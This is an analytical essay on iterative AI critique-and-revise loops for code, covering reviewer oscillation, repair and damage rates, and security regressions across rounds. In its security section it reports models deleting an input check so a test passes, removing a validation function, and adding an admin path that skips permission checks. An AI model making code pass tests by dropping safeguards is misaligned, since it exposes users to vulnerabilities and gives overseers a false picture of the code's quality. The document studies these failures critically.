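Code can also go back and forth when every critique is right. Suppose a failed login shows the message "There is no account with this address". A critic focused on security will object that an attacker can use the message to find out who has an account, so the revision changes it to "Wrong address or password". A critic focused on ease of use will then object that people who mistyped their address can't tell what went wrong, and ask for the first message back.

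If the loop alternates between these two critics, the message changes in every round, and each change is an improvement by the current critic's standard. A better model or a record of earlier versions wouldn't help unless somebody also decides which goal comes first. A single critic can produce the same effect if its instructions include two competing goals, such as short code and thorough error handling.

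### Reviewers who disagree on the remedy

Reviewers can agree on the fault and still ask for incompatible fixes. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes one such run, where one AI agent wrote code and several others reviewed it. The task was to make it safer for users to change their email address. Users would enter their password, receive a confirmation code at their old address, and enter that code before the address changed. The agent built this correctly but left in place an older, general request for updating user details, which still changed the email address immediately.

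The security reviewer reported the bypass in the first round. The agent then made the old route refuse any request that contained an email address. This broke other parts of the application, which routinely sent back the user's complete details, including the email address. The agent repaired that in round two, and four reviewers then reported the bypass again. The run ended at its three-round limit, after about half an hour. The bypass was still there, and 37 findings were open, seven of them serious enough to block the change.

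The two versions in this case are an update route that accepts a new email address, which is insecure, and one that refuses any request that contains one, which breaks other code. Contrast Security blames the wording of the reviews. One reviewer told the agent to "reject" such requests, another to "strip" the email address from them and a third to "ignore" it, and the agent received all three instructions in one flat list.

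This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Stripping the address and ignoring it have nearly the same effect, and either would have closed the bypass without breaking anything, so only "reject" really conflicted with the other wordings. Contrast Security also suggests that the agent revised one file at a time while the fix required two parts of the application to work together. Another run in which the reviewers agreed on one wording would have helped decide between these explanations.

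This is a single trial by Contrast Security, which sells security software and doesn't name the models it used. The company says most of its other runs settled without trouble, but gives no figures. The number of findings can also grow without any new fault in the code, since four reviewers who report the same bypass can add four findings to the list.

### A verdict that changes between runs

A critic may also contradict itself by chance. In *This Loop Keeps Finding Bugs My AI Swears Don’t Exist*, Ahmed (2026) describes submitting one design plan to three separate sessions of OpenAI's Codex, with the same model and essentially the same prompt. The first session found nothing wrong, the second found five gaps, and the third found three issues that neither of the others had mentioned. This is one developer's anecdote about a plan, not an experiment on code, and all eight points could have been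 valid. But it shows how much reviews can differ between sessions.

Suppose, for example, that a function can be written with or without a check that its input is positive. When the check is missing, 30% of the critic's reviews recommend adding it. When the check is there, 30% recommend removing it as redundant. Each version passes 70% of its reviews, but a loop that runs for 50 rounds will add or remove the check about 15 times. If the loop stopped at the first approval, it would need only 1.4 reviews on average, and nobody would notice that the reviews were inconsistent.

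Setting the temperature to zero reduces this kind of variation but may not remove it, as shown by the abstracts that changed again after a round with no changes.

### Lost history

Sometimes a loop undoes a change because the good reason for making it isn't passed on to the next round. Suppose a program stores the results of a slow database query to avoid repeating it. A critic that has just been given a report of out-of-date prices removes the stored results. In the next round, without that report, the critic finds only a slow query that runs a hundred times, so it adds the stored results back.

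A comment in the code would preserve the reason for a change, even in a loop with no other memory. Wang-Lin and colleagues prevented this in their small-edit experiments by telling the model not to add comments or describe its fix in the code. A readability loop can also prevent it by deleting comments, as GPT-5.1 did with most of the inline comments in the Java files.

If the prompt keeps the earlier versions, as in the general form of Self-Refine, it grows every round, so the model never gets the same prompt twice. Repeating an earlier program therefore no longer forces the loop into a cycle. The model can still undo its own changes, and probably will if the goals conflict, but it has the information it needs to avoid that.

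### Fifty rounds overnight

Long loops also occur in professional software development. The post *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes how Anthropic reviews changes to its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude writes about 90% of these changes. For every pull request (a proposed change to the shared code), several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. A separate security review follows. An open finding from either review blocks the change, so an agent must respond and go through another review before its change is accepted.

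One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of this in a single night. InfoQ's summary of the post, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), also lists a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change. The summary lists the two separately, so the reviewer's focus on old code may not have caused the long run, but it could easily produce one. Such a loop can continue without undoing anything, because a reviewer can keep finding new faults in a large codebase long after it would have run out of them in a small change. Each repair to the old code also makes the change bigger and gives the next review more to read.

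According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the post, the team has since limited the exchange to three rounds, after which the reviewer stops and asks the author to rethink the change. This is a good response to oscillation, because a conflict between two goals or two fixes usually needs a decision rather than another edit. The run at Contrast Security also stopped after three rounds, but the system there treated reaching the limit like any other ending.

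It is hard to say how much the limit improved the code. Wang reports that between June and September the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. But those figures cover the whole process, which also included automated tests, risk ratings and gradual release.

Other developers have had similar experiences. *What if loops are the problem?*, a talk notice from AI Tinkerers, mentions an AI code review that was still finding new reasons not to release the software on its thirteenth pass. paddo's pull request about payments went "round after round", with more refund bugs in each. Many of the bugs were real, and paddo suspects that earlier fixes had introduced some of the others. A high number of rounds therefore doesn't prove that a loop is oscillating. The test is whether the latest edits restore code that an earlier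 round removed.

The reviser can also break a cycle by rejecting bad advice. In paddo's set-up, a model from another company reviews the code after Claude, and Claude then checks each finding against the code and discards about one in four as wrong. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes a similar filter in a command that can look after a pull request for up to seven days. Claude fixes only the findings from its own review that it judges valid. This protects the code from some false alarms, but when the same model writes, reviews and filters, it may repeat the same error at each step and let a false alarm through.

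## Do more rounds make the code more correct?

More rounds make the code more correct as long as each round repairs more programs than it breaks. Loops that pass test results back to the model usually meet this condition, and most of the gain comes in the first round or two. Loops that rely only on the model's opinion often don't, especially if the first drafts were already good. The repair rate and the damage rate explain much of this pattern.

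### Two rates and a long-run share

Take a large collection of programs and let p be the share that is correct. One round repairs a fraction α of the incorrect programs and damages a fraction β of the correct ones. Since the incorrect programs make up 1 − p of the collection, the correct share gains α(1 − p) and loses βp:

p<sub>t+1</sub> = p<sub>t</sub> + α(1 − p<sub>t</sub>) − βp<sub>t</sub>.

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this is true by definition for a single round. It becomes a prediction only if we assume that the same two rates apply in every later round. That assumption gives a two-state model, in which all that matters about a program is whether it is correct. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same model for language models that answer one question repeatedly.

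The correct share stops moving when the gains equal the losses, α(1 − p) = βp. Solving for p gives the long-run share:

p* = α/(α + β).

Subtracting p* from both sides of the first equation shows how quickly the loop gets there:

p<sub>t+1</sub> − p* = (1 − α − β)(p<sub>t</sub> − p*).

Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − α − β. The quality of the first drafts affects the size of the initial gap, but not the share's final value.

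If α and β add up to more than 1, the factor is negative and the share overshoots in every round. If both rates equal 1, each round makes every correct program incorrect and every incorrect program correct. Wang-Lin and colleagues found cycles that included both correct and wrong versions, but in this case every program would cycle at once.

### A worked example

Each rate is the product of two others. To repair a program, the critic has to find the fault (the hit rate) and the reviser has to fix it (repair success). To damage one, the critic has to raise a false alarm and the needless edit has to break something. So

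α = hit rate × repair success,

β = false-alarm rate × breakage.

Suppose the critic catches 60% of the faulty programs and the reviser fixes half of those. The critic also objects to 20% of the correct programs, and one in five of the resulting edits breaks the program. Then each round fixes a share α = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the faulty programs and breaks a share β = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the correct ones. Over many rounds, the share of programs that are correct approaches α/(α + β) = 0.30/0.34, or about 88%. The gap between the current share and that limit shrinks by about a third per round.

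| Correct at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| 95% | 92.7% | 91.2% | 90.2% | 89.1% | 88.3% | 88.2% |

The same loop improves the first collection and makes the second worse. In both cases the largest change comes in round one, so we should expect smaller gains or losses in later rounds even if the critic works equally well in every round.

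The share of correct programs can stay stable while individual programs keep breaking and being repaired. At 88%, each round still breaks about 3.5% of all the programs and repairs the same number of others. A correct program lasts 25 rounds on average before the loop breaks it, and a broken one stays broken for about three. Someone who depends on one particular program might well see an intermittent fault, even though the average appears to have converged.

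A critic can reject a bad program for the wrong reason, so the hit rate must count only cases where it finds the actual fault. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) describes earlier work in which models often failed to find errors that they could correct once told the location. Better fault-finding would raise such a model's repair rate more than practice at fixing faults would.

### Better drafts are easier to spoil

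A round helps only if the repair rate α is greater than β × p/(1 − p), where β is the damage rate and p is the share of programs that are already correct. In Reitich's two examples, the repair rate has to be more than 3 times the damage rate when 75% of the programs are correct, and more than 19 times when 95% are. The required ratio rises with p because there are more correct programs to damage and fewer incorrect ones to repair.

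With the repair rate of 0.30 from the example, the loop fixes more programs than it breaks only if the damage rate stays below 12.9% when 70% of the drafts are correct, 1.6% when 95% are, and 0.3% when 99% are. If one in five needless edits breaks something, the critic can object to nearly two thirds of the correct programs in the 70% collection before the loop does more harm than good, but to fewer than 8% in the 95% collection. So a team that switches to a better model for writing code but keeps the same critic may turn a useful loop into a harmful one.

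The repair rate may also fall as the drafts improve, because the remaining faults are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) compared three models on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5, which got 66% of the answers right, corrected its own errors at 1.6 times the rate of a stronger model. The same could easily happen with code.

An older result with GPT-4 shows that a good first attempt leaves little room for improvement. Reitich reanalyses an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 had 191 of 200 mathematics answers right before reviewing them and 183 afterwards. GPT-4 must have spoiled at least 8 correct answers, if it fixed none of the nine wrong ones, and at most 17, if it fixed them all. This gives a damage rate of between 4% and 9% of the answers that were right at first. The published totals can't narrow that range, so experiments should record what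 happened to each answer as well as the averages before and after.

### How accurate are current critics?

The example's hit rate of 0.6 is too low for current models on short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review Python and Java programs, each in a correct version and a version with a planted bug. The models, which included GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, saw the written requirement and the code, but no test results. When the prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. When a model correctly rejected a program, its proposed fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time.

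This gives a repair rate of about 0.992 × 0.931 = 0.92. The damage rate depends on how many of the needless edits broke the program, and some did. If one in five did, the damage rate is 1.2% and the long-run share almost 99%. If all of them did, the damage rate is 5.9% and the long-run share 94%. A collection that starts at 95% would gain 3.5 points from a round in the first case and lose one point in the second. So even a critic with a nearly perfect hit rate can make good code slightly worse if its needless edits usually break correct programs.

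A real loop would probably do worse than this. The programs were short, and someone else had written them, so the reviewer didn't have to find errors caused by its own misunderstanding. On the tasks with the most thorough tests, only 85.1% of the fixes passed. Asking for a fix as well as a verdict also raised the false-alarm rate from 3.7% to 5.9%, and a critique-and-revise loop has to ask for fixes.

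False-alarm rates also vary much more between models than the rates of missed bugs do. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but their false-alarm rates ran from 2% to 59%. With a breakage rate of 20%, those false-alarm rates would give damage rates of 0.4% and 11.8%. If current critics find nearly every fault, the main reason to choose one over another is a lower false-alarm rate.

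Any such rate is accurate only if the programs are labelled correctly. Farrag was repeating a study by Jin and Chen, whose models had rejected 60.7% of the supposedly correct programs on average. With the original scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3%, more than three times their rate after Farrag corrected the labels. The original checking code for one of the three benchmarks defined its tests without running them. Even after a first audit, counterexamples exposed real defects in 79 more programs. Many of the apparent false alarms were therefore correct rejections, and the labelling errors had made the critics look more harmful than they were.

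### Predicting five rounds from one

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, arrived at the same equations for answers in general. They build on two measures from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). The Confidence Level (CL) is the chance that a correct answer stays correct, so it equals 1 − β. The Critique Score (CS) is the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct, so it equals α. Their formula for the accuracy after t rounds is

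Acc<sub>t</sub> = Upp − a<sup>t</sup>(Upp − Acc<sub>0</sub>), with Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS) and a = CL − CS.

Replacing CL and CS turns Upp into α/(α + β) and a into 1 − α − β. (Yang and colleagues write α where this formula has a, which invites confusion with the repair rate.)

To test the theory, they measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict the next few. They ran some combinations of eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight datasets for five rounds each. The predicted curves followed the measured ones closely. They also set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B to values from 0% to 100% by choosing which answers it began with. Every run approached the same final accuracy, as the theory predicts.

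Upp limits accuracy only in loops that start below it, although Yang and colleagues call it an upper bound. In their own test of a poor prompt, "Are you sure?", Llama 3 8B changed many correct answers to school mathematics problems to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell towards an Upp that was lower than its starting accuracy. The wording of the prompt changed the two rates, and therefore the long-run accuracy.

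They overstate the theory when they write that it "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning correction without outside evidence. The equations set a ceiling for any given pair of rates, but a better critic has better rates and so a higher ceiling, as the figures from late 2026 show.

The results may also not carry over to repeated critique of code. Only one of the eight datasets, HumanEval, consists of programming problems, and the prompt repeated the question instead of asking for a critique. The rates may stay fairly constant when a model answers afresh each time, but they probably change once a critic has removed the easy faults.

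### Why the repair rate falls

Constant rates are a poor assumption when some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose half of the incorrect programs contain simple faults, which a round repairs 55% of the time, and the other half contain hard ones, which it repairs only 5% of the time. The average repair rate is 30%, as in the worked example. But because round one repairs mostly simple faults, the programs still incorrect are harder to repair on average, and the rate drops to 21% in round two and 14% in round three. Ignoring damage, three rounds repair 53% of the programs, while a constant 30% rate would give 66%. With a damage rate of 4%, the long-run share of correct programs is 93% for the simple tasks and 56% for the hard ones. The average of the two is 74%, compared with the 88% forecast from the first round's rates.

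*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) has data on this question. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, each attempted the 164 short Python problems of HumanEval. After a failed attempt, the model received the problem, its latest program and the error message from the tests, and it had up to four rounds to repair the program. The table below adds up the counts for all seven models.

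| Round | Programs still failing before the round | Repaired in the round | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

If each round had fixed 34% of the remaining failing programs, about 43 would still have been failing after four rounds, but 110 were. Projecting the results of ten rounds from the first would therefore overestimate how many programs get fixed.

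Difficulty may not be the only cause. Arimbur set the temperature to zero and showed the model only its latest attempt, so a loop can get stuck returning the same wrong program every round. The repair rate for that program is then zero, even if a model that approached the fault differently could fix it easily.

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) found both effects in newer models. GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five first drafts for each task in four sets of Python and Java problems, then had ten attempts to revise the drafts that failed. Revision was 36 times more likely to fix a failing draft if another first draft for the same task had passed than if all five had failed. Whether the model could already solve the task predicted a successful fix far better (a correlation of 0.71) than did the share of tests the failing draft passed (0.31).

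So the loop mostly fixed programs for tasks the model could already solve. This fits a mixture of easy and hard tasks much better than a single repair rate for all of them. It also suggests that a fresh attempt might often have worked as well as a repair, but only a comparison using equal compute can settle that.

The gains came early here too, with 53% of the total improvement in passed tests coming on the first attempt. By then, the drafts that eventually recovered already had a pass rate 46 percentage points higher than the others. For about 38% of the drafts that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program ten times in a row.

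Even with the full history of earlier attempts in the prompt, about 49% of unrecovered drafts repeated the same program. The history made no significant difference to the overall recovery rate, and it lowered the rate on competition-level problems by 7.5 points. A model may be more likely to copy its failed program when the prompt contains it several times, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

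The damage rate can also change with what is in the prompt. Reitich had a model revise 357 Python programs that had passed their tests, first on its own and then with extra material from another model in the prompt. It broke 28 programs (8%) without the extra material and 100 (28%) with it. The reviser, the instruction and the tests were the same in both cases. In a loop, extra context often comes from a second agent and is meant to help, so it would be worth measuring the damage rate again whenever the prompt's contents change.

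### Loops with and without test results

The clearest comparison is in *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026), which tested a single round of two methods with seven models and three sets of Python problems. Self-Debug gives the model the results of running its program, while Self-Refine gives it only its own critique. Both methods started from the same first drafts, so neither could benefit from having better ones.

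| | Self-Debug (program runs) | Self-Refine (opinion only) |
|---|---|---|
| More programs correct | 16 of 21 cases | 4 of 21 cases |
| No change | 5 | 1 |
| Fewer programs correct | 0 | 16 |
| Largest change | +9.57 points | −8.07 points |

Self-Debug rarely broke a correct draft. Self-Refine often broke more drafts than it fixed, and it used more tokens than Self-Debug. Test results improved the code only when they exposed a failure and the model then fixed it.

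*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (ICLR 2026) reports that repeated critique in Self-Refine did not reliably raise the share of correct programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, and often lowered it. Critics reported flaws in working code, and the reviser introduced bugs while trying to fix those flaws. This happened even when the same model wrote and critiqued the code. Smaller critics, which should have saved money, made the problem worse and raised the total cost, because they kept sending the code back for another round.

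If a loop stops at the first approval and the critic's false-alarm rate is f, a correct program goes through f/(1 − f) needless edits on average, provided none of them breaks it. That is one edit for every four correct programs when f is 20%, and one for every correct program when f is 50%. Each edit uses tokens and could break the program. Madaan and colleagues reported gains from the same method in 2023, but their two code tasks were improving speed and readability, where a critic can't so easily turn a success into a failure.

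A similar split appears in work on formal specifications, which state in logic what a system should do. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares repairs based on a language model's diagnosis with those based on a fixed procedure called DRAGO. Across all runs, repairs based on the model's diagnosis damaged 1,006 of 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%), more than they fixed. Repairs based on DRAGO damaged 110 of 8,528 (1.3%).

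On one set of logic problems, Claude Haiku repaired 12.7% of all specifications using its own diagnosis and 13.2% using DRAGO's. The main difference was that it broke 7.7% of the correct specifications with its own diagnosis, compared with 1.3% with DRAGO's. These were specifications rather than programs, but the result suggests that an external signal can help even when it finds no additional faults, because it stops the critic from acting on faults that don't exist.

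The lack of any such signal probably also contributed to the high damage rates that Wang-Lin and colleagues measured.

### What has changed since 2023

Doubts about self-repair go back to experiments by Olausson and colleagues, in which poor feedback kept the gains small for Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models were given test results on HumanEval and the harder APPS problems. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, repair sometimes did no better than independently writing the same number of programs. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) notes that human debugging did substantially better than the models' own feedback.

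Newer models do better, at least on easy problems. In Arimbur's experiment, every model gained from repair, by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, rose from 67.1% to 76.8% on HumanEval, whereas the weaker models of 2023 had often failed to improve or had got worse. Arimbur attributes the gains to newer models being better at following instructions and interpreting error messages. Developers have also begun to train models to correct their own answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning over several turns in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*.

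Arimbur's reported gains should be discounted somewhat. The loop stopped as soon as a program passed the tests, so the damage rate was zero by design. The same tests supplied the error messages and determined the final score, so a program that passed them but failed on other inputs would count as repaired. Some repairs may also have changed only the text around the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro started at only 73.2% on HumanEval partly because its reasoning text interfered with the software that extracted the program, and it then showed the largest gain of the seven models, 17.1 points.

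The kind of fault matters as much as the model. In Arimbur's experiment, models eventually repaired about 77% of undefined names but only 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name shows exactly what is missing, but when a program gives a wrong answer, the model has to work out the cause. Asking the model for the cause before the fix helped. Two rounds of repair raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 12.2 points when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning about the error and by 6.7 when it didn't, although the runs' starting scores also differed by three points.

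Additional rounds can still help on harder problems. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) collected the 32 LeetCode problems that four models had failed most often and allowed ten attempts at each. The prompt included all earlier programs and results, and after a wrong answer the model saw the failing input and the expected output. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, kept solving more problems over the ten attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, which don't, often stopped improving after one or two. All four are now old, so a current reasoning model could well benefit from even more rounds.

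Part of that improvement would probably have happened without any feedback. The 32 problems were the ones with the most failures, so some of those failures were bad luck. Ten tries at a fairly high temperature will also produce some correct programs by chance, and the experiment had no control group of models that tried ten times without feedback.

Two of its cases show a fault that feedback helped to fix and one that it didn't. On a problem about the cheapest way to make all numbers in a list equal, o4-mini checked too few candidate answers. Each failing test exposed a missing candidate, and the third program passed every test. On a problem about paths in a tree, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a program that was too slow for the largest inputs. Every attempt passed more than 99% of the tests, but the program was still too slow after ten. The message that a program takes too long doesn't show which part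 to redesign. Overall, only about a fifth of the programs that ran out of time improved on the next attempt, compared with about a third of those that gave wrong answers. These figures count a program as improved if it passed just one more test than before.

Many projects have too few tests for such a loop. The model can write more, but it also has to predict the expected outputs, so these tests are hardly an external signal. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests* (2025) tried this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models. Wrong predictions misled the models when they checked their programs against outputs they had predicted. They did better when they looked at the values of variables while the program ran, without being told whether the test had passed. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a false-positive rate of 16.3% on MBPP for the self-written tests of an earlier system,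 Reflexion. A loop that relies on such tests can stop at a program that is still wrong.

### From code to description and back

*EVALOOP* (Fang, Ding and Xu, 2025) tests a loop without a critic. A model writes a program from a description, describes the program in words, writes a new program from that description, and so on. Fang and colleagues ran this for up to ten loops with 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 378 Python tasks. A run ended the first time a program failed its tests, so the repair rate was zero and the share of correct programs could only fall. It fell 5 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. For a model that started at 80%, this would mean that each loop broke roughly 0.7% to 3% of the programs that were still correct.

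One of these failures shows how code can get worse even when no one is looking for bugs. The task was to check whether a list contains consecutive whole numbers without duplicates. By the fourth loop, o3-mini's description no longer mentioned duplicates, and its program accepted lists that contained them. The program matched the later description, which had lost a requirement, but Fang and colleagues treat the earlier and later descriptions as equivalent and the failure as inconsistent reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B kept its programs correct for slightly longer on average than o1 and o4-mini, although it had started behind them, so a model that is better at writing code isn't necessarily better at preserving its meaning.

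## Does security get worse from round to round?

Security often gets worse when a loop pursues another goal, such as speed or new features, and nothing in the loop checks for security. When the model receives the findings of a security scanner, the scanner's own count usually improves, but independent checks confirm much less of the gain. (The scanners here are static analysers, programs that look for dangerous patterns in code without running it.)

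Three studies counted the security faults in code after each of several rounds of revision. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) and *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to improve code that started with its defences in place. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied repairs to Terraform code, which describes cloud infrastructure such as servers, storage and access rights.

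| | Shukla and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Agyekum and Santos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, then GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large |
| Starting code | 10 C and Java samples with no known vulnerabilities | 24 Python and Java modules with tests | The models' own drafts for 458 tasks |
| Request in each round | More speed, new features, better security or just "improve" | The same four kinds | Fix the errors from a syntax checker and a security scanner |
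| Rounds | 10 | 10 | Up to 5 |
| Amount of data | 40 chains, 400 outputs | 96 chains with GPT-4o, 288 with the other models | 5,968 timelines, 4,440 steps between scanned versions |
| What counted as a fault | Findings from three static analysers and a manual review | Warnings from the scanner Semgrep | A scanner check that passed before a repair and failed after it |
| Main result | 2.1 vulnerabilities per sample in the first rounds, 6.2 in the last | More warnings than at the start in 43.7% of GPT-4o chains; more serious warnings in 4.2–10.5% of the others | At least one broken check in 5.2% or 24.8% of steps, depending on the definition |

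### What the 37.6% counts

Later papers often cite Shukla and colleagues for a 37.6% rise in vulnerabilities after five rounds. The figure comes from their abstract, where it refers only to critical vulnerabilities, the most severe of four classes. The body of the paper doesn't include a count of critical vulnerabilities by round, so readers can't check the figure. A percentage rise also can't be calculated from the starting samples, because they had no known vulnerabilities. The baseline may be the output of round one, but Shukla and colleagues don't specify this. Agyekum and Santos repeat the figure without the word "critical" and set it beside the share of Terraform timelines with a broken check, although they acknowledge that the two measures differ.

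The counts in the body of the paper are more useful. The average sample had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to the most vulnerabilities in total (158), followed by requests for speed (124), vague requests to improve the code (67) and requests for better security (38). Requests for speed led to the largest number of critical vulnerabilities. In one chain of speed requests, GPT-4o removed the bounds checks from a memory-management function in round one. By round seven it had written a custom memory pool that used memory after releasing it.

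Even with the security prompts, only 27% of rounds brought a net improvement, and most of those were among the first three. Later rounds tended to cancel these gains. For example, GPT-4o sometimes replaced calls to a standard cryptographic library with its own code, or added layers of encryption that didn't fit together properly.

The samples had no known vulnerabilities at the start, so the number of vulnerabilities could only stay at zero or rise. The experiment can therefore show that a loop damages secure code, but not whether the same loop would improve ordinary code that already has faults.

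### Hardening prompts and other models

Chen and colleagues used slightly more varied code. Their 24 modules covered tasks such as logging in, querying a database and handling file paths, and each had 5 to 20 tests. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of the chains had more Semgrep warnings than at the start. The share was 52.8% when the prompts asked for new features, 44.5% when they were vague, 38.2% when they focused on performance and 28.6% when they explicitly asked for stronger security.

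This breakdown is hard to reconcile with the design. Dividing 96 chains equally among four kinds of request would give 24 of each, and 28.6% of 24 is 6.9, which is not a whole number of chains. The other three percentages don't give whole numbers either, and the four average 41.0%, not 43.7%. The ranking is more credible than the exact values, because Shukla and colleagues also found that feature requests were the most harmful and security requests the least.

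The figures were much lower in the 288 chains with other models, at 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. But these figures cover only critical and high-severity warnings, while the GPT-4o figure includes minor ones, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models. The average number of serious warnings per program hardly changed (+0.13, −0.01 and −0.13). Chen and colleagues call the degradation "prevalent" across models, which is too strong for these results.

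They also had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code, and it found more reliability problems, such as unfinished methods, in 42.5% to 52.5% of the chains. Those figures are doubtful because the overall share for DeepSeek-V3 is 46.9%, yet the share in each of its six task categories is at least 62.5%.

### Repairs that break a security check

The Terraform loop differs from the other two because the model receives security findings along with syntax errors. The findings come from Checkov, a scanner that runs numbered checks, such as whether stored data is encrypted. Agyekum and Santos tracked 30 of these checks. In 24.8% of the 4,440 steps, at least one check passed before the repair and failed after it.

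The rate was 28.1% for repairs that turned invalid code into valid code and 23.3% for the other steps. The 28.1% figure is the study's closest measure of how often getting code to work weakens its security, though valid Terraform code doesn't necessarily create the infrastructure the user asked for.

The inclusive definition behind these figures exaggerates the damage. If a configuration has one encrypted storage bucket and one unencrypted bucket, and the repair touches neither, the step still counts as a regression because the encryption check passes for the first bucket before the repair and fails for the second afterwards. A stricter definition, which requires the check to pass for every bucket before the repair and fail for every bucket afterwards, counts 5.2% of steps as regressions. But it misses a repair that removes the encryption from one of two encrypted buckets, so the true rate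 probably lies between the inclusive and strict rates. Under the strict definition, the extra risk after a syntax repair was no longer statistically significant.

Security still improved on average. The share of checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first drafts to 83.4% after four rounds, then slipped to 82.6% in the fifth. Steps that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps. According to an automatic classification, 79% of the harmful steps involved restructuring, in which the model reorganised the resources and could lose their security settings.

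About 37% of the broken checks passed again later, usually in the next round. Agyekum and Santos report that 28.5% of timelines had a check that went back and forth between passing and failing. This conflicts with their finding that only 13.8% of timelines had any regression, because a check that goes back and forth must at some point change from pass to fail. They may have treated gaps in the scan results differently in the two counts.

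### How a safeguard disappears

The likeliest explanation for these losses is that a loop preserves the requirements that something checks and gradually loses the others. This function opens a report by name:

```python
def read_report(name):
    if not re.fullmatch(r"[a-z0-9_-]+", name):
        raise ValueError("invalid report name")
    with open(f"reports/{name}.txt") as f:
        return f.read()
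```

Its only test opens a report called `march`. Now suppose the next request is to let users sort their reports into folders, with a new test that opens `2026/march`. The function rejects this name because the pattern doesn't allow a slash, and the quickest way to pass the test is to delete the check:

```python
def read_report(name):
    with open(f"reports/{name}.txt") as f:
        return f.read()
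```

Both tests now pass, but a user can ask for `../private/salaries` and read a file outside the reports folder. A safer revision would allow slashes and then check that the file is inside `reports`. No test requires that check, and in a loop without memory the next round starts from code that contains no trace of the old rule. o3-mini lost the rule about duplicates in much the same way when it rewrote programs from its own descriptions.

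Revision sometimes removes such a safeguard but almost never restores it. If each round has a 3% chance of removing it and no round restores it, it will be gone from 26% of programs after ten rounds and 78% after fifty. This drift can happen even if every round does exactly what the user asked.

Chen and colleagues found that a model asked to simplify some database code had deleted the function `validate_user_input`. The code still kept user input separate from the database command, so the deletion removed a back-up check without creating an obvious vulnerability, and neither Semgrep nor the scanner CodeQL reported anything. In another case, a model asked for an administrator shortcut added a path that skipped the permission checks, which is much more serious. Chen and colleagues count both as "latent security degradation", so their rates for hidden damage combine weakened back-up protection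 with real vulnerabilities.

Security feedback doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the Terraform loop, the model received a list of the checks its code failed but not the ones it passed, so it had no warning about what a rewrite might break. Agyekum and Santos suggest telling the model when a check has stopped passing, but haven't tested this.

The problem also appears when users keep changing their requirements. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) reports that the rate of correct and secure code fell by 20–27% on tasks spread over several turns, even for leading models, and fell further as the number of turns grew. Longer prompts alone didn't explain the decline. Models did worse when they made small edits than when they wrote complete programs, and more of the resulting code worked but was vulnerable.

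### A scanner as a gate, and a proposed remedy

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-Nano revise code, running a scanner after each round and rejecting any revision that added warnings. No chain ended with a larger number of serious Semgrep warnings than it had at the start. But Claude Opus 4.5 found an increase in hidden security problems in 20.8% of the chains, compared with 12.5% without this check.

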